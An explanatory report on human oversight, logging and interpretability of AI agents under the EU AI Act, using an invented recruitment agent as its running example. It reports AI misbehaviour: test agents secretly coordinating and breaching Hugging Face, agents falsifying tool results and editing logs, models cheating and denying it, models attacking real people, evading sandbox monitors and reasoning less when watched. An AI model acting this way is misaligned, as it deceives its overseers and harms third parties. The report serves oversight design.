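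Under all three answers, compliance thus depends on the particular agent. They differ mainly on how far limits on an agent's actions can make up for a lack of understanding. Limits work best where people can list the harmful actions in advance. The recruitment agent can reject or invite someone, alter a file or disclose personal data, and not much else. A general office agent with access to email, payments and the web can do harm in far more ways, so Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about foresight apply to it more strongly. Software outside the model has to enforce the limits because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to evade oversight may do so even when its instructions forbid it.

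### When oversight exists only on paper

An employer can appoint someone to oversee an AI system and give her a way to monitor it, yet still leave her unable to prevent its failures. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law at Leiden University, examines this problem in a book chapter on Article 14. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink warns that officials can be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. Nannini and colleagues cite Fink's description of such an overseer as a "liability sponge", someone who is blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented.

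Fink considers humans poor at checking the accuracy of algorithms but well suited to hearing the people a decision affects. If she is right, the officer might protect applicants better by listening to those who object than by trying to recalculate 2,700 scores. Fink also warns against relaxing other safeguards just because a human oversees the system.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 of an agent's proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour day, and approved harmful ones. The book treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and argues that the problem should be fixed earlier in the process, where the agent first relied on improper information. It notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its actions. An article in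 the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s JOLT Digest argues that a regulator who demands a task that people cannot reliably perform is in effect demanding a breach of duty. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act partly address this concern because they place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the overseer personally, but they do not prevent an employer from blaming the overseer internally.

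Data protection law already has a leading judgment on human involvement that has little effect on a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, which calculated how likely people were to repay. A bank used the scores when deciding on loans. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the Court had to decide whether the score itself could be the decision. It held that a score is a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

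Suppose the employer has the officer click "confirm" on each rejection, and she confirms 2,690 out of 2,700. By analogy with SCHUFA, the agent's score may still be the real decision, and Article 22 would then apply. The analogy is limited because SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court was not interpreting the AI Act. A high rate of agreement could also mean that the agent is usually right. To show that her involvement is real, the employer would need evidence that she examines the cases and notices wrong rejections.

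The EDPS similarly concludes, on practical grounds, that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it. Baum and Laux add that a person can take part in every decision and still not provide oversight in the sense of Article 14. Adding a mandatory click to the recruitment agent may therefore satisfy neither law.

### Standards and official guidance

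The practical details may eventually come from prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU's Official Journal cites it, it will become a harmonised standard, and providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Nannini and colleagues reported that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues, who take account of the Omnibus, still give that quarter as the expected date for the high-risk standards. Providers should check that the Official Journal has cited the standard before they rely on it.

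The European Commission has also promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Its draft guidelines on classification help a provider decide whether Article 14 applies to an agent, but they don't explain how to comply.

In the meantime, the most concrete official advice is a guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). The guide, dated 10 December 2025, is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. It advises that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate each of the system's actions, even if there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and having people review the results, because the effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. The recruitment agent in the example works this way, since it sends rejections without approval.

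This advice is stricter than the text of Article 14, and AESIA itself accepts that approving every action is often impossible at high volumes. The advice's practical effect depends on whether every tool call counts as an action or only every rejection. AESIA's two examples suggest that approving each rejection would be enough. In one, a doctor validates each insulin dose a system proposes, and in the other, an official validates the amount of aid for each family, but neither checks how the system reached its proposal.

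Whichever arrangement a deployer chooses, AESIA wants the system to have a mechanism for switching it off immediately. It also wants a record of what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided. For the recruitment agent, this record would show how often the officer changes a rejection and in which kinds of cases.

AESIA also suggests a way to test overseers for automation bias. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, or seeded faults, and the deployer would check whether its staff catch them. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because in live use a missed fault could become a real error, such as the rejection of a qualified applicant.

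## Recording what the agent did

The human resources officer can examine a doubtful rejection only if the agent has left a record of how it reached that decision. Article 12 of the Act requires providers to build systems that can produce such records, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep them. None of these articles specifies what an agent's record must contain.

### What the logging rules require

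*Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot a risk or a substantial modification, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The rule applies from the same dates as Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

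The Act specifies the minimum that logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to Article 12, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, asks whether the bodies that certify AI systems expect records for each action, each session or only each day. The post's author promotes his own logging tool, and nobody has officially answered his question.

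The recruitment agent's logs must help someone identify situations that may present a risk, so daily totals would not be enough. A daily count of rejections can't show that the agent overlooked a certificate, nor can one line per applicant with a score and an outcome. The safest reading is that the log should include at least every tool call that supplies information for a decision or changes something outside the agent. Nannini and colleagues list a draft standard on AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, among the supporting standards for the Act, and it may eventually settle the details.

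Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

Six months can be too short to detect slow change. In the earlier example, a one-year gap in a CV barely mattered in March but was enough for a rejection by September. An employer that deleted each log at the six-month minimum would have almost no March logs left by the end of September. But logs containing CVs are personal data, which the employer may not keep indefinitely. The employer can ease this conflict by keeping scores, reasons and version numbers longer than the CVs.

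Both duties cover only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically and that the company controls. If the provider runs the agent on its own servers, the employer may hold no logs, so it needs a contractual right to see the provider's. The mail server's log is the best proof that a rejection went out. But the agent does not generate that log, so arguably neither article requires anyone to keep it, and the employer would have to do so voluntarily.

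### What a usable trace contains

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe an agent's work as an "execution path", a sequence of steps that each have a type, an input and an output. They argue that many violations come from the sequence rather than any single step. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but sending an email outside the company just after reading confidential data may be a leak. The paper contains no experiments, but this example shows why a trace must preserve the order of the steps.

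Besides the type, input and output of each step, an overseer needs to know who or what started the action, because a rejection the agent initiated raises different questions from one a recruiter ordered. She also needs to know which permission the agent used, since it may have had access it did not need. The trace should identify the versions of the model, instructions, memory and tools in use. It should also record any human decision, including who made it and what that person saw, because an approval is also a step in the path.

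In this invented example, the agent rejects application 1187, for the job of warehouse manager, on 14 September. The trace below starts by recording what was in use: the 1 August model, version 12 of the instructions, version 5 of the tool list and version 257 of the notes. It then lists 40 steps, of which only the most important are shown.

| Step and time | Started by | Permission used | Tool call and input | Result |
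|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 09:14:02 | New application, under a rule the officer set on 1 September | Read job adverts | Fetch the requirements | Forklift licence required; threshold 60 |
| 2, 09:14:04 | Agent | Read applicant files | Fetch the CV | Mentions a forklift licence without a date |
| 9, 09:14:17 | Agent | Read applicant files | Search attachments for "forklift certificate" | No match |
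| 14, 09:14:26 | Agent | Read earlier applications | Search for the applicant's name | No match |
| 21, 09:14:38 | Agent | Read notes | Look up "gap in CV" | Three notes found |
| 33, 09:14:58 | Agent | Write scores | Save the score | 42, after 20 points off for the missing licence |
| 39, 09:15:08 | Agent | Send email | Send the rejection | Mail server accepted the message |
| 40, 09:15:10 | Agent | Write applicant files | Close the application | Status changed to "rejected" |

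The trace contains no human decision, so the officer can tell that nobody approved the rejection. She can also see that the agent searched the attachments for the certificate and found no match. The missing licence appears to have decided the outcome, because without the 20-point deduction the applicant would have scored 62 and passed. That conclusion assumes that the recorded deduction reflects how the model reached the score, which the officer cannot confirm from the trace.

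She also can't tell whether the applicant sent a certificate. The search tool would return "No match" if there was no certificate, but also if the file name was misspelled, as in "forklfit certificate". The provider could easily resolve this by having the tool record the names of all the attachments. The trace also doesn't show whether the email reached the applicant, since the mail server may have accepted the message and then failed to deliver it.

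The notes the agent looked up about gaps in CVs are harder to check, because the trace contains neither the text of the three notes nor their effect on the score. The officer can at least read the notes if the provider kept a copy, but if the agent has since overwritten the only copy, nobody can. Checking whether the agent treats similar applicants alike requires comparing many traces.

### Where the record breaks

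The record has gaps as soon as an agent hands work to another agent. If the recruitment agent asks a second company's agent to confirm the forklift licence and is told "not confirmed", only the second company's logs can show which register its agent searched and whether it spelled the applicant's name correctly.

Sometimes two agents cause a breach together, though neither agent's trace shows anything wrong. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads data about a deal and then assigns a task to a trading agent, whose reply may let the advisory agent combine restricted information from both sides. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, so a reviewer can find the breach only by reading both traces together. To make this possible, the agents must pass the same case number with every request,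 each agent must have its own login, and the companies must agree in advance to share the relevant logs.

Outside services cause similar problems even without a second agent. A calendar service may identify an interview by its own booking number and delete its logs after 30 days. Its clock may also run two minutes behind the employer's, so the invitation seems to precede the decision to send it. The agent's provider can avoid most of these problems by recording the service's booking number and reply when the agent calls the service.

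An agent that can write and run programs can also act outside the tools that the provider records. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small program to send emails directly, bypassing the company's controlled email tool. They consider this an emerging risk because most agents that companies now use cannot run code without restrictions. If an agent can, its own trace is not sufficient evidence of what it sent, and the missing entries have to come from the mail server.

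The agent may also report that it has finished when it has not. Suppose it runs a program to update 400 applicant files and reports success, but 12 files were open on someone's screen and did not change. The trace ends with "finished", although the database contains only 388 updated files. The officer could find the error by counting the updated files, but not by rereading the trace. The employer could run such checks every night, comparing the number of rejections in the traces with the numbers in the mail server's log and the applicant database. If the numbers differed, the officer would know where to look, though not what went wrong.

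### Telling drift from ordinary variation

Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent may take different steps on the same task. Different outcomes for two similar applicants therefore do not prove behavioural drift. The officer needs a way to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation.

Monthly totals are a weak test of whether an agent has started treating some applicants differently. If the recruitment agent rejects 90% of 3,000 applicants and each outcome is independent, chance alone will typically move the number of rejections by about 16 from month to month. Suppose 40 of the applicants each month have a one-year gap in their CV. In March the agent rejects 36 of them, the same share as everyone else, and in September it rejects all 40. If nothing else changes, the total rises by only four, which is well within the chance variation. A larger rise would be noticeable,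 but it could just as well come from a weaker group of applicants or a badly worded advert.

A better test changes only the suspected cause, the agent's notes, and keeps the model, instructions and tools the same. The provider invents an application with a one-year gap and runs it in a copy of the agent that cannot send emails, 100 times with the notes from March and 100 times with the notes from September. If the agent rejects the application 15 times with the March notes and 90 times with the September notes, the notes have changed its behaviour. An invented application also avoids the need to keep real CVs for longer.

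This test is possible only if someone saved the March notes. If the supplier also replaced the model in June, the provider needs the old model as well to separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the new model. A provider that rents its model should therefore ask the supplier how long each version will remain available.

Drift counts as a substantial modification under Article 3(23) only if it is unforeseen and affects compliance or the intended purpose. If the provider assessed and documented that the agent would learn which certificates recruiters usually ask for, and the agent then starts to request them earlier, this is planned behaviour. If the agent's notes unexpectedly change the order in which it opens files but don't affect its decisions, the change is probably harmless.

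The growing penalty for gaps in CVs, by contrast, would probably be a substantial modification. The provider did not foresee it, and it could lead the agent to reject qualified people who took parental leave, which would undermine the provider's case that the agent is accurate and its risks are acceptable. An unplanned change that led the agent to recommend which current employees to dismiss would probably also be a substantial modification, because the provider assessed the agent only for recruitment.

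Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. This rule would make little sense if only deliberate updates counted. That weakens an objection the provider could raise, that an agent that accumulates notes is working as built and so has not undergone the "change to an AI system" that the definition of substantial modification requires. The rule also suggests that a provider must record changes to an agent's memory if those changes can alter its decisions.

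### What deployed agents offer

Staufer, Feng and colleagues surveyed 30 leading agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), using public information and correspondence with the developers. They found that developers vary in transparency, and that most share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. A company choosing an agent may therefore struggle to tell from published material how well it could oversee that agent.

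The Index has a separate heading for monitoring and traces. Its entry for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* lists visible reasoning and an action trace that documents all activity. According to the entry, the agent needs the user's input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, and can sometimes continue if the user does not answer a request for feedback.

A trace on the user's screen helps during a task but does not by itself meet the logging rules. The employer must also be able to store the trace for six months and search it, and needs to know the model and memory versions to compare one month with another. The Index bases its description of a trace as complete on what developers disclose, not on a test. A buyer can test this by giving the agent a task in a trial account and comparing the trace with the logs of the email and database software the agent used.

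### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended them to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

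This was a developer's test, not a high-risk use under the Act, and OpenAI had left out safeguards that it applies to its products. But few other cases show in such detail what people can miss while agents are running and what they can recover later.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were communicating. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using a message board in the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI closed the weakness they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident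 response still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after a further alert. Its staff had discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach.

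*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more critical, telling Fortune that analysing agents' logs and traces "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

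OpenAI monitored the reasoning text of some agents, but mainly those its staff used for coding rather than those in research tests like this one. It says its current AI monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

From about 1,300 traces and a copy of the message board, the investigators could afterwards reconstruct how the attack grew, which agents gave instructions and what reasons agents recorded for joining. To check how complete their material was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the trace of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose traces they had accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

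Shared logins make it harder to tell which agent did what, because an entry under a shared login doesn't show which agent acted. Many of OpenAI's research agents used a single login to the internal software service until early July, when OpenAI removed that login from new research work. An employer that runs several agents under one staff account would have the same difficulty telling which of them altered an applicant's file.

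The traces still had important gaps. They did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Most traces were missing a small part of the agent's activity. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. They also could not question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. The provider of a recruitment agent would be in the same position if its supplier withdrew a model before anyone had tested it for drift.

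Agents deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 traces, or about 7%. The investigators found only small and obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents altered some logs within their reach, but that the investigators did not see them succeed in editing the original source of the traces. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 falsified traces unless OpenAI was describing other runs or other logs. Either way, deployers should have software outside the agent's control write and store the trace, and have someone compare it with the logs of the systems that the agent used.

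The investigation also took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, because the traces were too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. The investigators expect they missed other errors. An employer with a single human resources officer could not investigate one disputed rejection this way, so the provider has to record times, identities and versions while the agent is working, when they are easy to record.

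## Making the record understandable to a person

Even if the provider fills every gap in the trace of application 1187, the human resources officer still has to read 40 steps of requests, replies and pasted documents to find out why the agent rejected the applicant. The Act requires the provider to make that record easier to interpret but does not specify how.

### What the Act requires

Article 13(1), reproduced in the law firm activeMind.legal's *Article 13*, requires the operation of a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The system must also come with instructions that deployers can understand. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, Article 13(3) requires these instructions, where applicable, to describe what the system can do to help explain its output, give the deployer the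 information it needs to interpret that output, and describe the technical measures that make interpretation easier. Article 13 has the same starting dates as Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

Article 13 is about what the employer receives, while Article 14(4)(c) requires that the officer be able "to correctly interpret" the output. The European Commission's text adds that this takes into account the interpretation tools and methods available. A provider might read the addition as limiting the understanding expected of her to what current tools allow, while an authority might read it as requiring the provider to use the tools that exist. Under either reading, an explanation that satisfies the officer but is wrong does not meet the requirement, because her interpretation must be correct.

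Neither article requires anyone to explain the model's internal calculations. But if the officer thinks "No match" in application 1187 means that the applicant sent no certificate, she has misinterpreted the output, however clearly the screen displays it.

Three things could help her: the agent's own reasoning text, an explanation that a person or software writes for her, and an AI monitor, which is an AI model or other software that reads the trace and flags steps for a person. The entries below are invented.

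| Aid | What the officer might read about application 1187 | What she would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | "No forklift certificate found. Requirement not met. Deduct 20 points." | Whether something else, such as the gap in the CV, also lowered the score |
| Written explanation | "Rejected because the applicant has no forklift licence." | Whether the agent established this or only failed to find a certificate |
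| AI monitor | "Step 9 found no certificate, but the CV mentions a licence. Check the attachments." | Whether the monitor overlooked errors in other applications |

### Why reasoning text can leave out the reason

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece results from a large internal calculation. The model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them in later calculations. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that models write out their reasoning mainly because doing so improves their performance. Informing a reader is a side benefit, and the written steps may leave out some of what influences the calculation. For example, a one-year gap in a CV could lower the score a model gives without the written reasoning showing that it did.

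Turpin and colleagues already described unfaithful explanations of this kind in 2023, in much weaker models. Since then, organisations have come to rely more on models' written reasoning, and today's models can do more without it.

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what produced the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to notice that something is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one does not establish the other. Suppose the agent's text mentions an applicant's postcode but muddles how the score was produced. The text is unfaithful, but the officer can still see that the postcode needs checking. A text that accurately described 39 steps and omitted only the postcode would be mostly faithful, but the officer could not use it to find discrimination.

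Experimenters usually test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced it by adding a piece of information to a task and looking for its effect in the reasoning. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark described in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, compared a cue to the answer, which mainly affected the final response, with an extra condition that shaped the steps in between. The cue's influence was harder to detect. A rule about forklift licences works like the extra condition, since the agent has to apply it along the way and will probably write about it. A preference for certain postcodes works more like the cue, so if the result carries over to hiring, the officer will have more trouble detecting it.

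### What the UK's tests found

The most recent measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on its tests of models before their release. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had written in the institute's *Loss of Oversight* that they expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless someone intervened, based on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. The technical report behind the December article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

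One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working, and measured each problem's difficulty by the estimated time a strong student in mathematics competitions would need. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems of about six minutes.

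These minutes don't translate directly into hiring decisions, since judging a CV is a different kind of task from proving an inequality. But a recruiter can often score a CV in a few minutes, so an agent built on such a model may well be able to reach its score without writing down any of the considerations behind it. The reasoning text in its trace would then not be needed to produce the score.

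AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over texts of tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models that were explicitly told to omit content, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) points out that AISI gives no figures for how common such omissions are in ordinary use.

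Models can suspect that they are being tested or monitored, which affects how far anyone can trust the tests. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was undergoing an evaluation in 96% of the runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. A provider that tests its recruitment agent on invented applications may therefore collect reasoning that differs from what the agent will write about real ones. Considering whether a test is under way does not prove that an agent behaves differently because of it, but the provider cannot assume that the reasoning in tests and in real use will be alike.

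OpenAI reports the same trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that the company measured how much Astra's reasoning text would reveal misbehaviour, both in ordinary conditions and in conditions that encouraged the model to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" compared with its previous models. OpenAI also warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A software company that moves its recruitment agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra could therefore get a more capable agent with a less informative trace. If the company's instructions under Article 13 tell employers to rely on the reasoning text, it would have to check whether that advice still holds.

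### Whether the trend can be reversed

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well a model reasons without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some changes to their architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

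Some researchers hoped that difficult tasks would be an exception, because if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps that matter have to be in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that this is not guaranteed. The dispute matters more for long software projects than for the recruitment agent, whose individual decisions are probably too easy for the exception to apply.

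A more promising objection to pessimism comes from *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which presents a way to make monitorability an aim of a model's later training. This is compatible with AISI's view that the trend shows no sign of reversing by itself, since someone would have to choose this aim and perhaps accept drawbacks elsewhere. The software company behind the recruitment agent can't make that choice if it rents its model, but it can ask the supplier for monitorability results on each new version and make those results a condition of the contract.

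Reasoning text is more useful to the officer for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If the text mentions a postcode or a period of parental leave, she has good reason to open the case. If it mentions only the missing licence, she still knows little about whether anything else affected the score. Models may also act to avoid oversight, although in the cases OpenAI reported, their reasoning text still revealed this.

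### Explanations written for the overseer

Few recruiters will read raw reasoning text, and many could not get it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what suppliers disclose. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models return only summaries of their reasoning, which OpenAI justifies on safety grounds. Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Google's Vertex AI displays the full reasoning in its console, but a program that calls the model receives only a coded signature. The recruitment agent is such a program, so its provider's choice of supplier partly determines what the officer's employer can store.

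Because a summary is shorter than the reasoning, it can leave out the detail that matters most. The invented explanation in the table changed "the search found no certificate" to "the applicant has no forklift licence". The second statement is clear and a busy officer would accept it, but it hides the mistake she should be looking for.

How much a summary helps also depends on who reads it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues, who gave readers increasing amounts of information and had them predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much the summaries and traces helped depended substantially on how strong the reader was and whether the reader could see the original prompt. A provider should therefore be wary of relying on tests with its own engineers to show that an explanation works. The officer also needs to see the job requirements next to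 the explanation, or she can't tell whether the agent applied them properly.

If she instead asks the agent "Why did you reject this person?", the reply is newly generated text and may give reasons the agent did not use. When AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In separate tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its own reasoning. The later Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so, which suggests that the problem varies between models and that a provider has to test the one it uses.

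A harder case arose during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An officer who relied on the model's answers to direct questions would have concluded that it understood the boundary.

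Ordinary software can write a safer explanation by filling in a fixed form from the logged tool calls. For application 1187, the form might read: "Score 42, threshold 60. 20 points deducted for a missing forklift licence. The agent searched the attachments for 'forklift certificate' and found no match. The CV mentions a forklift licence." The form includes no speculation about the model's motives, and every line is backed by a log entry. But the deduction is only the figure that the agent saved, and the form can't show an influence that the agent never recorded.

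The provider can find out what drove the score by rerunning the application with one thing changed, as in the test for drift. For example, it could correct the spelling of the certificate's file name in a copy of application 1187. If the agent then usually gives a score of about 62, the applicant was denied an interview because of the missing certificate. If the score stays near 42, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. Each version needs many runs, so this method suits complaints and samples better than all 2,700 rejections. It also tests only the factors that someone thinks to change, so correcting file names would not reveal an effect of postcodes.

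### What AI monitors catch

With an AI monitor, the officer no longer has to choose which traces to open. The monitor reads each one, estimates how likely it is that something is wrong, and alerts her when that likelihood exceeds a certain level. AISI says the monitor is typically another advanced AI agent, which reviews both the monitored agent's actions and its reasoning text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says such a monitor can detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, and can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. It also says that many of the techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

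In one of AISI's December experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. The monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI does not disclose, reached 32%.

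According to 凤凰网, these percentages exclude the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of the total, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

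A monitor's score depends heavily on which cases testers choose. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one retired monitor missed 0.2 to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests and up to 23% in harder ones.

None of this shows how often a monitor would catch an unfair rejection. A monitor that catches sabotage may be poor at noticing that an agent has overlooked a certificate, or it may be better at this than at catching sabotage, because an innocent mistake is not disguised. The provider has to measure the catch rate on applications whose correct outcome it knows.

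It also has to measure false alarms, for which 凤凰网's account of the AISI tests gives no rate. Suppose 54 of the month's 2,700 rejections are wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound rejections would send the officer about 181 cases, of which 49 are real errors. She could manage that number, but nearly three in four alerts would be false, and she may start to dismiss them. A less sensitive monitor might catch 70% of the errors, with false alarms on 1% of the sound rejections. She would receive about 64 cases, but 16 people would lose their chance of the job without anyone noticing, up from five. The trade-off is much worse if the monitor judges each tool call separately, because a 1% false-alarm rate on 120,000 calls a month means 1,200 alerts, or 57 every working day.

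A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both run on the same model, both may treat "No match" as proof that there is no certificate. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors, often built from developers' own models, are now the main oversight of agents that AI companies use internally. It proposes that independent evaluators test claims about these monitors, including that they cover every place where agents run, would detect a serious breach, and can be trusted themselves. An employer could ask the seller of a recruitment agent whether the same claims hold for the agent's monitor. Coverage is the easiest to check, since a monitor that reads only finished traces cannot see the agent's work at another company.

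### Support for the overseer or a replacement

The Act permits AI monitors as aids, since nothing in Article 14 suggests that built-in oversight measures or interpretation tools can't use AI. But Articles 14(1) and 26(2) require oversight by natural persons, so an employer can't appoint a monitor as its overseer. A monitor also can't count as one of the two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5).

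The likely case falls between these clear ones, with a person holding the oversight role and software doing nearly all the monitoring. Remy Wehrung defended something close to this in June 2026 in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on Futurium, the European Commission's forum. He doubted that many organisations would have employees continuously supervise every AI-assisted decision, and expected monitoring and compliance agents to record the context of decisions, verify traceability and check whether a person could have intervened. In his view, complying with Article 14 may not require a human to perform every oversight activity.

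His case about volume is strong. No officer can read 120,000 tool calls a month, and a monitor does not tire after 200 sensible rejections. Much of his proposal also concerns evidence about the oversight. Software can record which documents the officer had on her screen and whether the email was still waiting when she decided. Those facts are lost unless they are recorded at the time.

Mototsugu Shiraki replied in the same Futurium discussion that automated monitoring can verify that someone performed an oversight step, but can't supply the reasons for that person's decision if nobody recorded them. For example, a log might show that the officer opened application 1187 for four minutes and confirmed the rejection, but not whether she had looked for the certificate.

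A more basic reply is that the person then oversees the monitor instead of the agent. If the officer sees only flagged cases, she may handle all 181 alerts perfectly and still be unable to notice a kind of error that the monitor never flags. Her position differs from that of a nurse watching a heart monitor, which measures a known quantity with a known error, and which the nurse can check by taking the patient's pulse. An AI monitor's output is a judgement, and its error rate depends on the cases it reviews.

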